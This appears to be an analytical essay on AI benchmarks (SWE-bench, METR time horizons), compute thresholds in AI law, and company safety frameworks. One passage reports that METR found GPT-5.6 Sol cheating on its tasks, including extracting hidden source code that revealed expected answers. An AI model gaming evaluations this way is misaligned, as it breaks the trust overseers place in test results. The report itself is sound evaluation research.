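OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic continued to report them for at least two later models, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's decision shows that one large user can easily leave a benchmark, even one it created. The previous 18 months of heavy use were not lock-in as Liebowitz and Margolis would define it, because nobody had an alternative they knew was better.

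### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement for Verified until it could finish new tests of its own. It had found two faults in Verified, remembered answers and flawed grading tests, but checked Pro only for the first before recommending it. It found fewer and milder cases of remembered answers in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair. It audited Pro's grading tests only after making the recommendation.

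OpenAI published the later audit in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process identified 200 broken tasks. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken. The true share could be higher, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed as closely.

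Pro, the replacement for Verified, shared its fault. Both benchmarks take their tasks automatically from the history of software projects. Programmers in those projects wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to make them accept every other correct solution. Pro's tasks therefore had overly strict tests and missing requirements, the two main problems in Verified. The engineers also judged that the main defect in 9.4 per cent of all Pro tasks was the opposite one, a test so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

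Pro scores may therefore be too high or too low. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3 per cent.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no successor. Pro had met the first three of the four conditions for re-routing: it existed, developers could run it, and at least some accepted its results. It failed the fourth, which was to avoid the fault that had spoiled Verified. The mistake also affected others who had put work into Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had set up its own runs of the benchmark for a public dashboard and describes them in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

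Individual coding benchmarks are fairly easy to replace, but the practice of taking tasks from public projects has lasted longer. It takes little work because programmers have already written both the problems and the tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch. It cites GDPval, in which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, as an example of more careful work, but calls that approach resource-intensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which accompanied the model's launch in September, led with other benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, so OpenAI will soon need a harder mathematics test too.

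### METR's time horizon

METR tried to avoid this cycle by using a measure with no upper limit, the 50 per cent time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

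METR first pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

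Because the result is in hours, METR can add harder tasks as models improve and still plot old and new models on one graph. It did this in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

| | First suite (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
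| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. Most of these shifts were within the stated margins of error, but together they made progress since 2023 look about 20 per cent faster. METR thought this was probably because the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

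The suite is weakest at its longest tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR relies on estimated human times for 26 of them. Timing people directly would be slow. Three people attempting each of thirty 40-hour tasks would need 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, even if nobody failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 20 per cent but affected early models less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned that such statistical choices mattered more as the suite neared saturation. By May, METR's public tracker carried a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

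METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to raise the score, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which is roughly 18 months of AI progress at the pace of one doubling every four months.

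### Why the series is hard to give up

Many people who don't run the tests depend on METR's series. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A Google DeepMind engineer has described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI risks. Other analysts now convert general capability scores into time horizons for models that METR has never measured. Hours of human work have become a shared unit, which people would probably keep using for a while even if METR stopped testing.

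A successor, however well funded, would also be unable to test models that developers have withdrawn. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer available. For the earliest models on the graph, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, it kept the old figures and joined them to the new ones. A new organisation with a better test would have to start its series with today's models, and it would need years to build the long comparison that draws people to METR's.

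METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders have been able to examine its analysis. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. These results suggest that the series measures the pace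 of progress more reliably than the level any one model has reached, so a rule that took effect at a fixed number of hours would depend on the less reliable measurement.

Re-analysing old results is much easier than producing new ones. Some of METR's tasks are private, which protects them from the contamination that damaged SWE-bench Verified but prevents others from running the full suite on a new model. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model and skips some releases. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it had not measured. No other organisation could quickly take over the series in its current form.

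AI companies have begun to publish a possible alternative, based on the tasks their own researchers give AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such records to argue that forecasts built on METR's series greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure that includes some adjustments of his own, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's series give figures 33 and 41 times as long.

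Much of this gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while real research is messier. METR also measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the work. Experts who already know a project could be up to ten times faster, so the same task would count as shorter if METR timed them instead. Naam is right that anyone forecasting the automation of research should give weight to records of actual research. But those records would be a poor replacement for METR's series, because the mix of tasks changes with what a company's staff request, outsiders cannot rerun the tasks, and the company is measuring itself.

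*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new suite METR published on 20 November 2026, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Much as railways kept Stephenson's track width after replacing his rails, METR has kept its unit and graph while replacing many of its tasks and its testing software.

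AI may already be making it easier to find faults in tests, while people still have to do most of the work of writing better ones. AI agents helped OpenAI find the faults in SWE-bench Pro. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

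### Shared testing software

Benchmarks need software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the model's commands, and records and grades the outcome. METR wrote its own system, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026 it announced that it had moved to Inspect, a free program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI. METR describes Inspect as widely adopted.

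Before relying on Inspect, METR ran five models through the same tasks on both systems.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences were small compared with the margins of error. However, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria when compared task by task. METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the setup, including the wording of their instructions. When METR repeated the exercise with three models on the new tasks, the results nearly matched.

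METR's move shows that an evaluator can give up a system even after investing in building it. The switch seems to have taken only modest effort, but METR was moving to software that others already used. Increasing returns encourage that kind of move and would discourage an evaluator from leaving Inspect.

Shared software makes results easier to compare. Two evaluators who use Inspect can exchange a test as a file and know that differences in their results don't come from using different programs. A new evaluator can begin work without writing thousands of lines of code. The international network notes that Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, come with many public benchmarks. That saves more time, but it also gives those benchmarks an advantage over others that may be better.

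A single fault in shared software can reach every user. CAIS ran SWE-bench Pro on Harbor, another shared framework, and found several problems in Harbor during its first large runs. Until CAIS submitted fixes, anyone else using Harbor in the same way could have hit the same problems. The fixes then became available to all users, which would not have happened if each had run a private system with its own bugs.

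Faults that stop a program are fairly easy to notice. A subtler one, such as a time limit that cuts off slow models, could lower the results of every evaluator using the same software, and their matching results would seem to confirm each other. METR had a second system to compare with, and without it would not have noticed that two models did better with Vivaria. Shared software still seems worth having, since most evaluators are small and would otherwise spend much of their effort on tools. They could reduce the risk by occasionally running a few models on a second system, as METR did during its move, though somebody would have to pay to maintain it.

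Open code makes it easier in some ways to leave a testing system such as Inspect. Users pay no licence fee and can read and change the program. If the British government stopped funding Inspect, others could continue developing the existing code. But an evaluator that switched to another system would still have to rewrite its tests, retrain its staff, and rerun old models to check whether its earlier results still held. Open code also makes Inspect easier to adopt, so evaluators can converge on it faster, which makes leaving less attractive. And because Inspect is already free, a rival can't win its first users by charging less.

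### Shared procedures

Evaluators can also share a method without sharing a test or a program. The international network's guidance covers choosing a purpose, defining what to measure, selecting a benchmark, running it and checking for errors. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three of the network's principles for designing a test come from that draft, which are that results should be comparable, test conditions should match real use, and costs should be controlled. The draft therefore helped shape guidance for evaluators in ten jurisdictions before it was final.

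The guidance constrains evaluators little so far because it is voluntary and general. An evaluator could have followed most of it using SWE-bench Verified, METR's tasks or some future test. It also recommends checking whether a benchmark is saturated or contaminated, which should encourage evaluators to stop using benchmarks sooner when they no longer work well.

The guidance's choice of subject could have more influence. The network began with tests that a computer can grade automatically, because new evaluators are likely to run these first. It left out others, including tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. These are harder to standardise, and some are more directly relevant to danger. The guidance warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. If new organisations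 hire staff and buy equipment for automated tests first, they may later struggle to justify the slower kinds.

The members have left some questions open on purpose. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, after meeting in San Diego in 2025 they agreed that report templates help make evaluations transparent, but did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. They also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the tools around a model, but had no settled method for doing so. Settling either question early would have made reports more uniform, but might have tied them to the tests of 2025.

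*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard only for reports on benchmark tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. Developers who follow it state, among other things, which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards, how they graded the answers, how people performed on the same questions, and what result would have changed their conclusion. If publishing some details would be dangerous, the developer can give them to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report that it received them.

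A developer can replace every test it uses and still report its results in the STREAM format, so STREAM offers some of the benefits of a common standard without requiring a particular benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues labelled it version 1 because they expected to revise it. However, a developer can follow STREAM and still use a bad test. For example, developers who follow it describe their quality control, and in 2024 OpenAI could have answered truthfully that three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified.

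## Training-compute thresholds in law

Unlike a benchmark, which a company can drop whenever it likes, a legal threshold applies until somebody with authority changes it. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have used training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, to decide which models need closer oversight. The best-known figure, 10^26 operations, comes from an executive order by President Biden that lasted less than fifteen months. California later wrote the same figure into a statute.

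### What the thresholds count

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) apply to this total, however long the training takes, although journalists and officials sometimes mistakenly add "per second".

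A developer can estimate the total training operations with simple multiplication. Each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about six operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the figure that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists for that model.

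Developers choose both numbers before they start, so they know roughly when they will cross a threshold. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 operations after 29 days and 10^26 after 289 days. The drafters of the EU's AI Act relied on this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to a recital in the Act about the planning that training requires, including allocating computing resources in advance. Providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it.

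An outsider can sometimes check a model's training compute too. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can work out a customer's total use. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, needs a finished model and usually the developer's cooperation. Compute also tracked capability fairly well at the time, since the strongest models had generally taken the most computation to train.

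### How 10^26 outlived its order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

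The EU's figure, 10^25, also dates from 2023. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above this figure poses "systemic risk", which brings additional duties. The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, which counted at least 201 models at that level.

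The EU and US thresholds differ only tenfold, but in 2024 they covered very different sets of models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, which put both above the EU threshold and below the US one. The US threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that the people who wrote such rules called them an imperfect starting point for distinguishing that generation from existing systems.

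President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California's legislature had used the order's compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties but uses the same 10^26 threshold.

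The best evidence of why the number survived is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It traces the bill to SB 1047, the EU's Act and a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto. The analysis justifies using compute but doesn't separately argue for 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25. The drafters seem to have inherited the figure. It was probably also convenient, because it covered very few models while they were narrowing the bill to win over opponents.

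The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26, together with a training cost above $100 million. New York has since enacted an amended version, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with California's as measures built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

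This looks like increasing returns on a small scale. A company that already tracks whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP can comply with a second law that uses the same threshold at little extra cost, and a legislator who copies the figure does not have to defend a new one. The use of FLOP as the unit has spread further than any single threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set thresholds, all in FLOP, but the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also use compute as a sign of whether a developer should have foreseen harm.

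### What the measure misses

Developers can now improve a model's results by spending more computation each time someone uses it. The model may reason at greater length, or produce many answers and pick the best. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts would produce a correct answer about 89 per cent of the time, with no further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24, because the developer makes up the difference during use. A model like that would fall below the thresholds in both Europe and California, so neither would work as a backup for the other.

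When a model needs heavy computation during use, its users must pay for that computation with every task, which limits how widely a small group could exploit the model. This recurring cost does little to protect against one determined user with a large budget.

Better algorithms also weaken the thresholds. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10^25 three years later. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, to get similar abilities with much less computation.

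Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute was bringing larger gains at the time. A regulator ranking the two models by training compute would therefore probably have placed the less capable one higher. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so this mismatch may be temporary.

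SB 53 deals with part of this problem. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but not computation during use. There is also some doubt about whether a company that adapts another developer's model must count that developer's computation. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, Qwen. If the original computation counts, Airbnb might become a "frontier developer" by fine-tuning a model for customer service. If it doesn't, a firm could adapt a powerful open model and stay outside the law, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation.

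As training budgets grow, more models cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Interpolating between those dates at a constant growth rate gives about 60 models above 10^25 and 10 above 10^26 by November 2026. Even the 2025 figures are estimates, because most developers don't publish their training compute.

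A compute threshold meant to identify models that could do a certain amount of damage should fall as algorithms improve, as Egan and Heim foresaw in 2023. They added that it could rise if society became better at managing the risks. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day should instead rise as budgets grow. The American and European laws mostly aim at the most advanced models. A threshold that keeps up with those models will gradually stop covering older ones that once caused alarm, even though the older models remain just as capable.

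### Is a first filter enough?

Computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

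*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the same position, but notes that better data and model designs can raise capability without more computation. LawAI, a legal research institute, answers the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary by comparing it to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which could as easily be 66. It accepts that the numbers will need updating.

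Most later authors take a position close to Heim and Koessler's. Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for initial screening but cannot regulate what happens after training. Hooker was right about how quickly the measure would weaken, but her objection is strongest against a rule that relies on compute alone. A company can also work out a model's number of parameters or its expected training cost, which SB 1047 used, before training begins, but like compute, these measure what goes into a model rather than what it can do.

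One proposed refinement is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If algorithms have become five times as efficient since a reference date, 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. This would fix the drift in principle, but regulators would need to agree on a figure for the improvement, and AI companies hold much of the evidence internally.

The strength of the filter defence depends on the second stage, when the models caught by the threshold are examined more closely. That examination will clear the harmless models, but nobody examines the dangerous ones that the threshold misses. This favours a low threshold with light initial duties, and a way to add models that fall below it.

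EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations presents a systemic risk, but the provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can consider test results, the size of the training data and the number of users, among other factors.

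California's law has no mechanism for covering a dangerous model below its compute threshold, so regulating one would take a new law. Above the threshold of 10^26 operations, large companies must carry out a further assessment, testing for dangerous capabilities under their own safety frameworks. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might later require further legislation.

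### How the numbers can change

| Rule | Compute line | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce Department | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | No change in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26, plus $100 million training cost | A state agency, every year | Newsom vetoed the bill |
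| SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million revenue | The legislature, after yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

The Commission has the easiest procedure still in force for changing a threshold. It can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, though the Commission judges when that is.

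The Commission has been under pressure to update the compute threshold for more than a year. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states that September. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for a threshold of 10^26. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but postponed work on the broader criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed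 to an update by April. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the July 2026 amendments to the Act, made just before the rules became enforceable, also left the threshold unchanged.

Switching costs do not explain this delay very well, since changing one number would not force any company to replace equipment or retrain staff. But on the April 2025 estimates, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have cut the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk from about 30 to two. The Commission would then have had to rely on designating models individually, using criteria it has postponed developing.

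While drafting AI legislation, California's legislators weakened the procedure for updating its definitions. Under *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. The final version, narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, has the Department of Technology advise the legislature each year. This fits Pierson's account of politics, in which people who expect to lose later contests try to make today's settlement hard to change. Companies gain some certainty from the change, but an outdated definition will stay in force until legislators vote to replace it.

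The department can recommend a different measure as well as a different number. The experts Newsom appointed had urged policymakers to keep a way "to change the metrics altogether". But the statute's criteria for the review favour compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple that judgement is and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion and often on the others. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards, so each new jurisdiction that adopts 10^26 gives California another reason to keep it.

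The department stopped taking public comments at the end of May 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no completed report in August.

SB 53's revenue test partly offsets the problems of a poorly set compute threshold. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less face only basic reporting duties even if their models pass 10^26 operations, so small firms will not fall under the full requirements just because training gets cheaper. Legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million during drafting. Revenue is easy to verify and does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with no product on sale yet could train the world's most capable model and face only the basic duties.

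Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, identifies "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyber operations rather than by training compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies were to develop classified benchmarks for this and define the term by 1 August. A capability test could catch a model trained with too little computation to reach a compute threshold. However, companies take part voluntarily, and a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will qualify. Outside researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks by examining the tasks and rerunning the tests, which they will not be able to do with classified benchmarks.

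## Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

California's SB 53 covers developers above a compute threshold, and those developers write most of the rules they must follow. The law requires each large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies had been publishing such policies voluntarily since 2023. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, removed its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

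### Planning for a capability before it appears

Painter (2025) writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR, where he directs policy, worked out the idea of if-then commitments in early 2023 with advisers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A developer first lists the dangerous abilities it couldn't yet handle safely in a model. It then tests for each ability and decides in advance which safeguards each would require. If a model shows one of these abilities before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops work on more capable models until they are.

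If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would need to make it refuse such requests reliably. The developer would also need to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who had them could retrain the model to stop refusing. A model that could automate AI research might need protection against foreign governments, and Painter doubted that such protection was technically possible yet.

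The plan appealed to people who disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Someone who thought dangerous models were decades away had little reason to object, since companies needed the costly safeguards only if tests showed that a model was dangerous. Painter also saw an effect inside companies, where managers tended to treat security and safety as secondary to building products. They hired more people to work on safeguards once a missing one could delay the next model.

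Anthropic adopted the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. This was reasonable, but it also postponed the most demanding commitments.

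Anthropic says the policy changed what it built. To meet ASL-3, the company developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it put the full set of ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the classifiers exist, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones.

### How other companies took it up

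Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy the policy. By its account, OpenAI (with its Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish their own frameworks with capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Up to 20 companies had signed by the time of Painter's talk, and he called the result a "pseudo-standard" that let people compare the safety plans of very different companies.

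Each new framework made the next one easier to write. Painter found that companies rarely asked METR to justify particular security measures. They had their own experts and mostly needed to know what other companies had promised. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also provided sample wording and blank sections for developers to fill in. It drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and partly on existing company policies, and METR released it into the public domain. Such a template saves a newcomer a lot of work, but anything it omits could also be missing from several companies' frameworks.

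Following a framework is a far greater burden for some developers than for others. One person told Painter that a startup of 30 people might have to stop its research and move its whole team to security work. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold spares most small companies this burden.

### What the laws fixed

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity, safety incidents, risks from its own internal use of models, and the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The section does not set those thresholds or require a developer to stop at any of them.

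| | What California's law requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A description of how the developer sets and assesses thresholds | The thresholds and the tests |
| Safeguards | A description of how it applies them | Which safeguards, and whether to pause without them |
| Outside evaluators | A description of how it uses them, and a summary of their part in each release | Which evaluators, and how much access they get |
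| Changes to the framework | The new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Whether the change makes the framework stricter or weaker |

Legislators knew they were asking for little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "a very light-touch approach".

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless she could replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a version that combined much of the Californian text with some of New York's own provisions. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

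The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects in nearly the same words, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

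These penalties also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to finish a laboratory study before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but it could skip the study and still comply if it had promised only to "consider relevant evidence". New York's requirement for detail may limit this, depending on how strictly officials interpret it. However, the penalties are so small that the risk of bad publicity probably matters more to a large developer.

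### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ended that promise in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's first reason was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

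Painter had anticipated this problem a year earlier. Developers' main safety argument was that their models could not do dangerous things, and they needed tasks that the models failed to support it. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours. Models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours, so he expected models to master even these tasks soon.

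The other reasons were political and practical. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the danger became clearer, but found that they had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It also thought one company might not be able to reach the higher safety levels alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the strongest of its five security levels for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

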